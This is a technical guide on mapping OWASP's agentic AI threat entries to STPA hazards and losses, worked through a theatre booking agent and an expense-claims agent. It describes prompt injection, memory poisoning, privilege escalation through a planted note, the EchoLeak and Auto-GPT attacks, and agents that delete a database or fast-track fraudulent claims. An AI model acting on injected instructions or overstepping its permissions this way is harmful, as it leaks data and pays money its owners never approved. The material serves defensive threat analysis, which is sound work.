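It is best to split T7 into two rows, one with an attacker and one without. If they share a row, a successful test against prompt injection will look like evidence about behaviour that needs no injection. Baek and colleagues include deceptive misalignment only where somebody induces it, implants it or could exploit it as a security failure. That limit is reasonable for a survey of attacks, but in a crosswalk it would exclude the part of T7 that safety analysts are most likely to recognise.

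T5 has a milder form of the same problem. Its name contains the word "attacks", and all four of its scenarios have an attacker plant the false information. But OWASP's introduction also describes an agent that simply mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one, after which other agents approve it. OWASP is also inconsistent about how T5 relates to T7. It describes some overlap between them in one place and calls T7 distinct from hallucinations in another.

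Unlike the other entries, T8 is defined by an absence. Nobody can trace the agent's actions because logging is insufficient or decisions are opaque. Several of its examples, however, are attacks on existing logs. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions. Missing traceability and attacks on logs need separate rows too, since better logging would fix the first but might only give the attacker more to delete. MAESTRO adds a variant in which the attacker leaves the logs alone and hides the evidence under thousands of ordinary-looking entries.

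"Organised by attack" fairly describes perhaps two thirds of the list. Most of the remaining entries name problems that can arise with or without an attacker. T17's definition is about compromise, but OWASP files the Replit coding agent's deletion of a database there, which involved no attacker.

### Splitting entries into scenarios

A threat scenario is one concrete course of events in a named system that falls under a threat entry. OWASP's detailed section has 66 short scenarios for the seventeen entries, and three example systems add more: an office assistant, a set of home security cameras and an agent that processes expense claims. These scenarios are useful starting points, but most of the 66 refer only to a type of system, such as "an AI booking system", so the analyst still has to rewrite them for the system at hand.

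A usable scenario has to specify who or what starts it, what the agent receives, what the agent wrongly takes to be true, and which command it gives as a result. It should also list the conditions that have to hold. In the fourth scenario under T2, for example, an attacker puts false information into an agent's persistent memory and the agent acts on it in later sessions. Suppose the theatre lets its agent keep notes on regular customers. A stranger writes in, posing as the secretary of a local school, and says that the school always takes 500 seats. The agent saves this as a note. Three weeks later the real secretary asks for "the usual seats for Friday", and the agent looks up the note and gives the Reserve command for 500 seats.

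This version adds three conditions to the original. The agent saves notes from unverified messages, files them under the name the writer gives, and doesn't repeat the number back before booking. Somebody at the theatre can check each of these. A reviewer can also disagree with the scenario, which is hard to do with one sentence about "manipulated data".

One catalogue scenario may produce several threat entries or none. The sixth scenario under T2, for example, produces none for the theatre's agent, because it involves misusing a shell (a tool for running commands on a computer) and this agent has no shell. The analyst should record that reason instead of deleting the line, because a developer might add a shell later.

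Other scenarios are hard to rewrite because their wording is unclear. Under T6, for example, an attacker manipulates an agent's "self-improvement mechanisms" and introduces learning patterns that gradually alter its decisions, but it is hard to tell what the attacker would type, or where. If the analyst can't turn such an entry into events after a fair attempt, they should pass it to someone who knows the agent's design, with a note that the wording is the obstacle. Inventing an attack to fill the row would be worse, since later readers would take it as a finding.

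A lack of published testing is a poor reason to drop a scenario. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that carried out attacks on agents and released materials such as code. Most of the evidence concerned reasoning, memory and tools in single agents, with less coverage of complex multi-agent threats. They note that this describes the studies they selected and doesn't rule out work elsewhere. An analyst whose system has several agents will probably find less published evidence for T12 to T14 and will have to rely more on tests of that system.

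### Merging duplicates

The theatre's poisoned note came from T2, but it would fit T1 just as well. The overlap is visible in the titles of scenarios 4 to 6 under T2, which are all "Tool Misuse or Agent Hijacking" by way of memory poisoning, a vector database and prompt injection respectively. A vector database stores text so that an agent can retrieve passages with a similar meaning. OWASP treats poisoned entries in it as part of the agent's long-term memory, so scenarios 4 and 5 both overlap with T1. Scenario 6 overlaps with T6, because the injected text changes the agent's goal, and with T11, because the agent runs a malicious command.

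OWASP acknowledges some of this overlap, since its definition of T6 refers back to the agent hijacking described under T2. Its extent is clearer in the worked example of the office assistant, which lists eleven entries. Examples under eight of them (T1, T2, T6, T7, T8, T9, T11 and T15) begin with indirect prompt injection. The attacker usually wants to extract data, and the route varies between a calendar invitation, a link, an email and a memory that leaks data in every later session. A team that counts these as eight threats will overestimate how many ways into the system it has examined, and will later find that all eight rows depend on one filter.

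A practical rule is to merge two scenarios when one test would exercise both and the same change to the system would stop both. By that rule, the poisoned note needs only one row, although it comes from both T1 and T2. An injected instruction that the agent follows immediately needs a separate row, because checking what goes into memory would stop the note but not the instruction. The note can also do its damage weeks after the attacker has gone.

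The merged row should keep every number that led to it, for example "T1; T2 scenario 4". Somebody will eventually ask what the team did about T1, perhaps because a contract lists it, and should be able to search for the answer. Labels such as those of Baek and colleagues can help spot duplicates before merging. For example, two scenarios that both cross the boundary between agent and tool and both affect reasoning are worth comparing. The labels can't replace the written scenario, because they don't record the sequence of events. In the theatre, a note saved before the order is an attack, but one saved afterwards only records what happened.

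Threats with the same outcome shouldn't always be merged, because they may need different controls. T4, T13 and T14 all end with an overloaded system. Under T4, an attacker triggers many agents at once and exhausts the system's computing resources. Under T13, rogue agents flood the system with task requests. Under T14, a person swamps the agents with high-priority tasks so that they miss real threats. A limit on the number of tasks might stop all three, but a limit per outside user wouldn't stop a rogue agent that already has a trusted account. If the team isn't sure whether to merge rows, it should keep them separate. It can combine them later, but an analyst who inherits a merged row can't easily work out what went into it.

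### The Top 10 as an alternative list

A team could instead start from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose entries run from ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) released the "for 2026" edition on 9 December 2025, and NeuralTrust still treats it as current in a guide updated in October 2026.

The two lists are easy to confuse because the initiative behind both is called ASI. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions' *The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) Top 10* (2026) lists threats from memory poisoning to overwhelming human oversight, which are T1 and T10 in the longer catalogue. The actual Top 10 starts with Agent Goal Hijack and ends with Rogue Agents.

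Sotiropoulos says one goal of the Top 10 is to provide a mapping to the longer catalogue. The pairs below come from comparing the published definitions, not from OWASP's official mapping. A team that has to cite the official mapping should copy it from the Top 10 itself.

| Top 10 entry | Closest T entries | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | T6 | Little |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | T2 | Also covers ambiguous prompts and excessive permissions |
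| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | T3, T9, T14 | Combines permissions, impersonation and delegation |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T17 | Stresses components that the agent loads while running |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | T11 | Little |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | T1 | Little |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | T12, T16 | Combines messages and protocols |
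| ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 | Can start from any single fault |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | T15 | Little |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | T7, T13 | Combines compromised agents with agents that drift |

T4, T8 and T10 have no obvious counterpart in the Top 10. ASI09 is close to T10, but T10 is about reviewers overwhelmed by the number of requests, and a reviewer who approves a payment out of misplaced trust has a different problem. The Top 10 covers missing records (T8) through a principle instead of an entry. NeuralTrust gives "Strong Observability" as one of the two ideas on which OWASP built the list.

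The Top 10 also includes risks that don't require an attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI02 includes misuse caused by ambiguous prompts, and ASI03 includes agents that unintentionally leak inherited credentials. The Top 10's definitions need the same checking as the longer list's. In Sotiropoulos's slides, ASI01 appears as both Goal Hijack and Behavior Hijack. The explanation of how ASI08 works repeats the one for ASI06 almost word for word. This looks like a copying error, because a cascade can begin with a single false alarm and no poisoned memory.

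The Top 10's main advantage is its examples, many of which come from real incidents or demonstrations. For ASI01, Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments out of the organisation, without the user clicking on anything. For ASI05, the agent Auto-GPT visits a web page with instructions to download and run a script. Auto-GPT runs the script in a container meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine, but the script escapes through a misconfiguration. Both examples already include the sequence of events that a threat scenario needs.

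Incidents are less useful for matching the two lists. In 2025 an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into the source code of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update, but the instruction didn't work as intended. OWASP's catalogue lists this incident under T17, supply chain, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate ASI02, tool misuse, in the post that announced both documents. Both classifications are defensible, because the instruction arrived through the supply chain and would have used the agent's legitimate tools. But someone who matched entries by incident would conclude that T17 and ASI02 are the same threat.

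The seventeen entries are a better starting point for a crosswalk than the Top 10, mainly because they include T4, T8 and T10 and separate some threats that the Top 10 combines. The ASI numbers can go in an extra column for colleagues and customers who know only the shorter list. A team that has already committed to the Top 10 can use that list, provided it adds the three missing entries.

Neither list covers everything an attacker might do. For general threats to web applications, programming interfaces and language models, OWASP recommends other documents, including MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or getting data out, and a technique is one way of achieving it. An OWASP entry such as T2 can cover a whole attack, which would usually appear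 in ATLAS as a series of techniques. ATLAS is therefore more useful for filling in the steps of a scenario than for supplying the rows of the table.

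## Linking a threat to a hazard and a loss

Once the scenarios are ready, the analyst can link them to the hazard analysis. Each link is a claim that, in this system, a particular scenario can cause a particular unsafe control action. The hazard analysis provides the rest of the chain, from the unsafe control action to the hazard and then to the loss.

A claim that links a threat to a hazard has to name the system, because the same threat does different harm in different systems. OWASP works through T2, Tool Misuse, for three example systems. In the office assistant, an attacker gets the agent to search the user's data and send out what it finds in a calendar invitation. In the home security cameras, the agent clears the intrusion log, so nobody notices a break-in. In the expense system, the agent emails customer records to a stranger. An analyst can identify the hazard T2 causes only for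 a particular system, for example by working out what a fake invoice could do in the expense system.

An analyst who writes "can" instead of "will" claims that events could take this course if certain conditions hold, but makes no claim about how often they would. A colleague can refute the link by showing that one of the conditions doesn't hold, for example because the agent has no way to send email. Fifty failed attempts to trick the agent would make the link less worrying but wouldn't refute it, since the fifty-first might work.

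Each step in the chain from scenario to loss needs a different kind of support. The step from scenario to unsafe control action depends on how a language model and the software around it react to some input, which someone can test. The step from unsafe control action to hazard depends on the design of the rest of the system. For example, if the payment system pays whatever the agent approves, a wrong approval is enough to cause the hazard. The step from hazard to loss is a worst-case judgement that the safety analyst made with the stakeholders. A security analyst who joins the work late usually has to supply only the first step, but should still check that the later steps hold for that scenario.

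### Why the usual relationship types don't fit

Most published guidance on crosswalks covers joining similar kinds of documents, such as two security standards. The fullest guide comes from NIST, which uses it for mappings to its own publications. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) criticize many mappings for pairing two items without explaining how they relate. For example, a table may pair one standard's control on identity governance with NIST's control on account management without showing whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. Scarfone and colleagues reserve the term "concept crosswalk" for such bare pairs, though they note that people use "crosswalk" inconsistently.

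They also define three styles that record more:

| Style | Relationship types | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Subset of, intersects with, equal, superset of, no relationship | Comparing two versions of a standard |
| Supportive | Supports, is supported by, identical, equivalent, contrary, no relationship | Showing which controls help to achieve which outcomes |
| Structural | Parent-child | Recording the hierarchy inside one document |

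A set theory link also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (the wording), semantic (the meaning) or functional (the result of carrying the item out). For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both have an item on managing identities and credentials. One refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", so the items intersect in wording. They are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

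The relations "equal", "subset" and "intersects with" don't describe causes. A fake invoice isn't "equal" to the agent emailing records out, because stopping the invoice wouldn't stop the agent from sending records to the wrong person after picking the wrong address. The invoice isn't a "subset" of the email either, because it isn't part of the email. "Intersects with" doesn't express cause just because both descriptions mention customer records.

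The "supports" relationship is the closest match to the claim an analyst makes about a threat. Scarfone and colleagues define it to mean that A, alone or in combination with other things, can help to achieve B in whole or in part. Replacing "achieve" with "cause" gives nearly the analyst's claim. The optional properties also apply. A supporting item can be an "example of" how to achieve something, "integral to" it, or a prerequisite that "precedes" it. Almost every threat link would be an "example of", because an unsafe control action normally has other possible causes.

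"Supports" is still a poor choice of word, because Scarfone and colleagues intend it for things that people want to achieve, such as a certificate authority that helps an organisation to verify identities. "T2 supports H2" would read oddly in a safety document. They also acknowledge that their approach has no way to map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles where theirs don't fit. They ask anyone considering one to contact NIST first, which matters mainly to those who want to submit a mapping to NIST's repository. A team that builds a crosswalk for its own system can define one relationship type, "can cause", and use it throughout.

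They recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of tenuous ones is useless. When linking a threat to a hazard and a loss, the analyst should still record only direct relationships, but should include those that look weak and note the doubt, because one of them may be the only link to the worst loss.

Recent crosswalks for AI security mostly concern controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares the controls in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix with those in AIUC-1, a standard to which organisations can certify. It is meant to help organisations that already hold the AIUC-1 certificate meet the Matrix's requirements. The set theory types would work well for this mapping because one control can be a subset of another.

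OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard to the risks in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A company that follows the standard can look up the agentic risks its controls address, and a company that starts from the Top 10 can look up suitable controls. The document also identifies eight priority areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is broader, with 51 vulnerabilities from four lists and controls from 25 frameworks.

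Both OWASP documents link risks to relevant controls, which helps someone who has already found how a threat could lead to a loss and wants to prevent it. But a general table can't show whether a fake invoice could make a particular expense system leak customer records, because that depends on what the system's agent can read and where it can send email.

### The expense agent

OWASP's third example system is an agent that extracts information from employees' expense claims, processes the attached documents and routes the claims through the company's financial workflow. OWASP lists nine threat entries for it, each with a risk and an example, but no losses or hazards. The hazard analysis below is an illustration and not OWASP's work.

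Suppose the agent approves claims up to a limit and sends larger ones to a human reviewer. The payment system pays any claim that either of them has approved. The agent can also send email and ask a role service for extra rights. The company's two administrator roles are payments administrator, which can release payments, and records administrator, which can open customer and employee files.

The company wants to avoid three losses:

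- L1: The company pays money that it does not owe.
- L2: The company discloses confidential data.
- L3: Employees receive money for valid claims late or never.

Four hazards follow from them. The codes have no hyphen, to keep them apart from the theatre's:

- H1: The system pays a false claim [L1].
- H2: Records reach a recipient whom nobody has approved [L2].
- H3: Valid claims pass their payment deadline [L3].
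- H4: The agent holds rights beyond its role [L1, L2].

H1 is very close to L1. A stricter analyst would place it earlier, when a false claim has been approved but not yet paid. H4 is a more typical hazard, because an agent with too many rights may process claims correctly for months before anything goes wrong.

The analyst then goes through the agent's commands and finds five unsafe control actions:

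| Unsafe control action | Type | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| U1: The agent approves a false claim | Given | H1 |
| U2: The agent emails records to a recipient whom nobody has approved | Given | H2 |
| U3: The agent does not send a claim above the limit to a reviewer | Withheld | H1 |
| U4: The agent sends the reviewer more claims than the reviewer can check | Given | H1, H3 |
| U5: The agent takes an administrator role that its task does not need | Given | H4 |

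U3 does no harm when the high-value claim is genuine, but in the worst case the claim is false and nobody reviews it. U4 leads to two hazards because an overloaded reviewer may approve false claims or delay valid ones.

A full STPA of this agent would produce a longer table that included, for instance, the agent leaving a valid claim unapproved. The five actions resemble OWASP's examples for this system because they have to show how links work, so their close match with the catalogue is not evidence that it is complete.

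### What goes in a row

Each row of the crosswalk records one chain in eight columns: scenario, preconditions, unsafe control action, hazard, loss, reason, evidence and analyst. If one scenario leads to two unsafe control actions, it gets two rows.

In OWASP's example for T2, an attacker submits a "malformed but syntactically valid" invoice that tricks the agent into exporting customer records and emailing them to the attacker's domain. The agent does so without further checks because the email tool is a trusted function.

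In the example for T3 (Privilege Compromise), an attacker writes a request that makes the agent switch from a restricted role to an administrator role. The attack works because the system checks roles poorly. The agent then has unrestricted access to the company's financial systems. The T3 row below uses a narrower role that can only make payments.

| Column | T2 row | T3 row |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | OWASP-1.1-T2. Posing as a hotel, an outsider sends an employee an invoice, and the employee attaches it to a claim. The invoice passes the format check but contains an instruction to send customer records to an "auditor". The agent takes this for a request from the finance department and emails the records. | OWASP-1.1-T3. An employee submits a false claim with a note that the finance director has made the agent payments administrator. The agent believes the note and asks the role service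 for the role. The service grants it. |
| Preconditions | The agent can read customer records. It acts on instructions in attachments. The email tool accepts any address. Nobody checks emails before they leave. | The agent may ask for roles. The service grants the payments role to any known agent, but a manager must approve the records role. The payments role can release payments by claim number and cannot open records. |
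| Unsafe control action | U2 | U5 |
| Hazard | H2 | H4 |
| Loss | L2 | L1 |
| Reason | The attacker's address is not an approved one, and the records contain customers' personal data. | With this role, the agent can release payments that no reviewer has seen. The role gives no access to records, so L2 does not follow. |
| Evidence | OWASP's example, which is hypothetical. Email settings of 5 October 2026, which allow any address. No test yet. | Definition of the payments role, exported on 5 October 2026. No test of the role service yet. |
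| Analyst | Security lead, 5 October 2026. No second reader yet. | Security lead, 5 October 2026. No second reader yet. |

Identifying the preconditions takes the most work, and it often reveals something useful before anyone runs a test. In the T2 row, the first question for the system's owner is why an agent that handles employees' expenses can read customer records. OWASP doesn't explain this in its example. If the agent doesn't need that access, the owner can remove it, which breaks this chain whatever the invoice contains.

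All the preconditions in a row must hold, so a control that makes any one of them false breaks the chain. This also helps to sort OWASP's mitigations. For T3, OWASP recommends validating access dynamically, monitoring role changes and auditing operations that use elevated privileges. If the role service checked who had authorised the change, it would refuse the request and U5 would not lead to H4. Monitoring and auditing come too late to prevent H4, but they can shorten the time the agent spends in it, which is worthwhile if somebody reads the alerts before the next payment run.

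The reason column should explain why this scenario leads to this loss. Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to document a rationale for every relationship, and they suggest completing a standard sentence to make the work less abstract. This table could use "In the expense system, [scenario] can cause the agent to [unsafe control action], because [reason]." Reading the completed sentence aloud will expose some bad links. For example, there is no obvious reason why the fake hotel invoice would cause the agent to send the reviewer more claims than the reviewer can check.

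Writing down the reason also lets a reviewer dispute it. For example, a reviewer who knows the payment system might point out that payments administrators can see the bank details of everyone they pay. If so, a precondition in the T3 row is false, and the scenario may lead to L2 after all. The analyst would then correct the row and add another for L2.

Evidence needs a separate column because an analyst can have an excellent reason without any evidence for it. In the T3 row, for example, the exported role definition shows what the agent could do with the payments role, but not whether the agent would believe the employee's note. An analyst who marked this row "verified" would be claiming too much. It is better to name each item of evidence and the step it supports.

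The last column records who made the judgement and when. Scarfone and colleagues warn that mappers don't write down the perspectives they bring to the work, and that later users may understand the same concepts differently. They recommend mapping a representative sample first and having other experts review it. For the expense agent, a few rows would probably show whether the safety and security teams mean the same thing by "records" or "approved recipient".

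### How stored pairs create a false path

Filling in eight columns for every chain is slow, so a team may prefer to keep two short tables, one linking threats to hazards and one linking hazards to losses. The hazard analysis already contains the second table. The team can then look up a threat's hazards in the first table and the losses from those hazards in the second, but combining the tables this way can produce chains that no analyst claimed.

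In the expense system, T3 leads to H4, and H4 leads to L1 and L2. H4 leads to L2 because the agent might end up with the records role, for example if a technician grants it during a software migration and forgets to remove it. The two short tables still link T3 to L2, even though the attacker in the T3 row gets only the payments role, which can't open any records.

The lookup is a Boolean matrix product, in which 1 stands for a link and 0 for none. Let A be the table of threats and hazards:

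| A | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let B be the table of hazards and losses:

| B | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product C links a threat t to a loss l if at least one hazard h connects them:

C(t, l) = OR over all hazards h of [A(t, h) AND B(h, l)]

For T3 and L2, the four hazards give

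C(T3, L2) = (0 AND 0) OR (0 AND 1) OR (0 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1) = 1

The last bracket, for H4, produces the false link. The stored rows give a different result for T3:

| Threat and method | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2, from the product | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T2, from whole chains | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T3, from the product | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T3, from whole chains | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the pairs don't record which version of the hazard is involved. A 1 in A means that some scenario under the threat leads to the hazard, and a 1 in B means that some version of the hazard leads to the loss. The two versions may differ, so it is a mistake to infer from these entries alone that the threat can lead to the loss. Database designers call this mistake a connection trap. Similarly, if the bus from a village to the nearest town runs only on Mondays and the train from the town to the coast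 runs only on Saturdays, a villager can't use them for a day trip to the coast.

Joining pairs through a shared middle item is safe for some relationships. If one control is a subset of a second, and the second is a subset of a third, then the first is a subset of the third. Causes do not necessarily behave the same way, though people who have worked with such crosswalks may expect them to. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. They were writing about supportive relationships, but the warning also applies to causes.

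A false link can mislead people even when including it seems the cautious choice. Suppose the company's data protection officer asks for every threat that leads to L2. The product returns T2 and T3. The company repairs the role service first because that is easier, and reports that it has dealt with one of the two threats to confidential data. The repair was worth making because of L1, but the fake invoice still works and no customer's records are any safer.

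The number of false links can grow quickly when many chains pass through the same hazard. If ten threats lead to H4 and each can cause only one of H4's two losses, the product contains twenty links between threats and losses, and ten of them are false.

Storing whole chains prevents this. Let R(t, h, l) be 1 if the crosswalk has a row that contains that threat, that hazard and that loss together. The table of threats and losses is then

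D(t, l) = OR over all hazards h of R(t, h, l)

No row contains both T3 and L2, so D is 0 for that pair. The product in effect replaces R(t, h, l) with A(t, h) AND B(h, l), so using it means assuming that every threat that reaches a hazard can cause all of that hazard's losses.

Whoever maintains the crosswalk should keep the rows as the master copy and generate any summaries from them, because a team can't recover the rows from the two short tables. Listing several hazards and losses in one row brings back the false path, because a reader who sees "H2, H4" in one cell and "L1, L2" in the next can't tell which hazard goes with which loss.

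The product, C, is still useful as a list of candidates. As long as A and B include all the pairs in the rows, C contains every link recorded in D. An analyst can check whether each link that is in C but not in D reflects a real chain that somebody overlooked. For T3 and L2, the answer is in the reason column.

Adding the unsafe control action to the short tables doesn't solve the problem, because T3 leads to U5, U5 leads to H4, and H4 still leads to both losses. The analyst could solve it by splitting H4 into one hazard for excess payment rights and another for excess access to records, so that T3 leads only to the first. The split is a good idea if the two hazards need different controls anyway. But an analyst who splits a hazard every time two chains share it and lead to different losses will soon have far more than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas suggest. The analyst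 also may not have permission to change the hazard analysis.

STPA assumes that safeguards can fail, as with the theatre's ten-seat cap, so a safety analyst could reasonably want to keep the link from T3 to L2 in case somebody widens the payments role next year. But the two short tables don't record that possibility, and they would contain the same link even if the role could never open a record. An analyst who thinks the limit could fail should write a separate row, with "the payments role can also open records" as a precondition and L2 as the loss. That row makes the claim explicit, so a colleague can check it against the role definition.

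The same mistake can happen when a team joins its own crosswalk to a published one. Suppose the company wants AIUC-1 requirements that would help against T3. OWASP's crosswalk to AIUC-1 uses the Top 10, where T3 shares the entry ASI03 with impersonation and delegation. A requirement could therefore be linked to ASI03 because it prevents impersonation, yet do nothing about an agent that asks for a role under its own name. The entries aren't interchangeable, even though Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe version 1.1 of the longer catalogue as synchronised with the Top 10. Before the company cites such a requirement as a control for T3, somebody has to read it and check that it would make one of the preconditions in the T3 row false.

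## Reading a table of many-to-many links

A crosswalk with one chain per row becomes hard to take in once it runs to several pages. Most readers will want a grid instead, with a row for each threat entry and a column for each hazard. For the expense agent, OWASP gives examples for nine entries (T1, T2, T3, T6, T7, T8, T10, T12 and T13), and the agent has four hazards (H1 to H4), so the grid has 36 cells.

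### Filling the grid

The examples fill some cells directly. The two rows already written link T2 to H2 (records reach an unapproved recipient) and T3 to H4 (excess rights). Four more examples end in H1, the payment of a false claim:

- T1, Memory Poisoning: An attacker keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a fraudulent transaction. The agent flags them at first, but its memory gradually adapts and it starts to approve them as normal (U1).
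- T6, Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation: Hidden instructions in a document convince the agent that speed matters more than security, so it approves high-value transactions without verification (U3).
- T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors: An attacker exploits the agent's processing deadlines. The agent fast-tracks fraudulent transactions to meet them (U1).
- T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop: A prompt injection makes the agent escalate thousands of low-priority requests, and weary reviewers wave through high-value fraud (U4).

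OWASP doesn't mention delays under T10. But a reviewer with thousands of pointless requests to get through will probably reach some valid claims after their deadline, which is H3. The analyst can add a T10–H3 link and mark it as an inference, which brings the total to seven. T8, T12 and T13 have no links, because their examples either conceal a fraud or take place in payroll.

The count of seven is too low because OWASP gives only one example per entry for this system, so the analyst should ask what else an attacker could make the agent do from the same foothold.

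For T1, suppose the agent keeps notes on past claims and on the businesses and addresses that appear in them. Someone with a grudge against a hotel could submit crude forgeries in its name until the agent distrusts all its invoices. Employees who stayed there would then go unpaid past the deadline. The short analysis left out the unsafe control action involved, in which the agent does not approve a valid claim, so it is added as U6. Another attacker could mention an "auditor's" address in claim after claim until the agent's notes list it as a regular contact, and then ask for records (U2). T1 therefore gains links to H3 and H2, but not to H4, because this agent keeps no notes about its own role. OWASP's general scenarios for memory poisoning also vary widely, from free charter flights to undetected cyberattacks.

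In T6, the attacker writes the hidden instruction and can choose which check the agent skips. If the agent skips the check on an email address, it may send records to a stranger, so T6 gains a link to H2. Skipping checks wouldn't make valid claims late, and the role service, not the agent, checks roles, so T6 gains no link to H3 or H4.

A link from T7 to H2 is doubtful. The agent again puts speed ahead of security, but it does so because of a transaction deadline, and outgoing emails have no deadline. A link from T3 to H1 is also doubtful. An agent with the payments role could release the money for a false claim, which is H1, but the T3 row already traces that payment from H4 to L1, so a second link would count the same money twice.

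The finished grid has ten links. Each cell names the unsafe control action, and "added" marks the links that go beyond OWASP's examples.

| Threat entry | H1: false claim paid | H2: records reach unapproved recipient | H3: valid claims late | H4: excess rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | U1 | U2 (added) | U6 (added) | – |
| T2 Tool Misuse | – | U2 | – | – |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | – | – | – | U5 |
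| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | U3 | U2 (added) | – | – |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | U1 | – | – | – |
| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | – | – | – | – |
| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | U4 | – | U4 (added) | – |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | – | – | – | – |
| T13 Rogue Agents | – | – | – | – |
| Number of links | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A dash means that the analyst looked for a chain and found none. A cell that nobody has considered yet should stay blank, so that readers can still tell the two cases apart a year later.

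Another analyst could reasonably count twelve links. If T6 covers every instruction hidden in a document, it also leads to H3 and H4, because OWASP's example for T10 begins with a prompt injection and the T3 row begins with a note attached to a claim. Either reading of T6 works as long as the analyst writes it down and applies it consistently.

Each row shows the hazards an attacker could cause through one threat. Poisoned memory (T1), for example, can cause three of the four hazards, so a team that tests it only with fraudulent claims has tested one of its three links. Each column shows every listed threat the company has to stop to prevent one hazard.

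### Several threats with one outcome

Long columns are common. The office assistant, which OWASP calls an enterprise copilot, has one. In the examples for five of its eleven entries, data leaves the company:

| Threat entry | How the attacker gets in | How the data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Indirect prompt injection that stays in memory | Unspecified, but every time the user engages with the copilot |
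| T2 Tool Misuse | Indirect prompt injection | In a calendar invitation to the attacker |
| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | Indirect prompt injection in an email | In a link that the user clicks, or through a chain of tools |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | Indirect prompt injection | By email, while the user receives a correct summary |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | A poisoned prompt template from a remote source | Through steps that the copilot suggests during routine work |

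In a grid for the copilot, all five entries would have a mark in the same column. A security team could try to break these chains at either end. A perfect filter for injected instructions would stop the first four but not T17, where the harmful text arrives as part of the copilot's own prompt. No such filter exists, and Van hamme and colleagues argue that current defences can make injection less likely but can't eliminate it, so they put more weight on limiting what an injected instruction can do.

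At the other end, the team would have to restrict calendar invitations, links, emails and any other tool that can send data out. That is more work, but it also helps when the attacker finds a new way in. It doesn't fully deal with T17 if the user carries out the suggested steps in a program the copilot doesn't control.

The grid also leaves out some differences between the five examples. The link under T6 works only if someone clicks it. Van hamme and colleagues account for this in their analysis of a booking-platform agent, rating a link as moderately likely to get past existing controls and an image that loads by itself as highly likely. The poisoned memory under T1 keeps leaking data even after the original email is deleted. The rows behind the grid should include these details because anyone planning a response will need them.

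### Why the number of links doesn't measure risk

The number of links is a poor target for managers to reduce because it depends partly on how the catalogue is divided into entries. OWASP's definition of T1 covers both short-term and long-term memory. If the company split T1 into two entries and each kept the links to H1, H2 and H3, the grid would have 13 links instead of ten, even though the agent, its tools and its attackers were the same.

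Published lists differ in this way. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) lists ten threats to an agent that monitors a computer network. It has separate entries for manipulated memory and for a poisoned knowledge base, whereas OWASP counts poisoned vector databases under T1. It also has separate entries for goal manipulation, chain-of-thought manipulation, and exploitation of planning and reasoning, although OWASP's T6 covers most of the same material. Switching from one list to the other would change a team's number of links.

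Counting the links also hides differences in their severity. The single link under H4 could let the agent release payments that no reviewer has seen, while a link under H3 might delay one employee's train fare by a week.

Scoring each entry seems like an improvement. Zambare and colleagues rate every threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability (how easily an attacker could carry it out), and multiply the three ratings. Resource exhaustion gets the maximum, 27. Four other threats have examples in which the agent overlooks or misreads an attack on the network:

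| Threat | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | The agent takes an attack for a normal backup | 18 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | An attacker disguises a flood of traffic as load balancing | 18 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An altered alert history makes the agent miss a repeated attack | 12 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | False threat intelligence leads to a misclassification | 9 |

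All four have the highest impact rating. Their scores add up to 57, more than twice the score for resource exhaustion, but that total counts the harm from a missed attack four times. Zambare and colleagues use the scores to rank the threats rather than adding them. This causes a different problem, because resource exhaustion comes first and a reader can't easily see that four of the threats below it could have much the same result.

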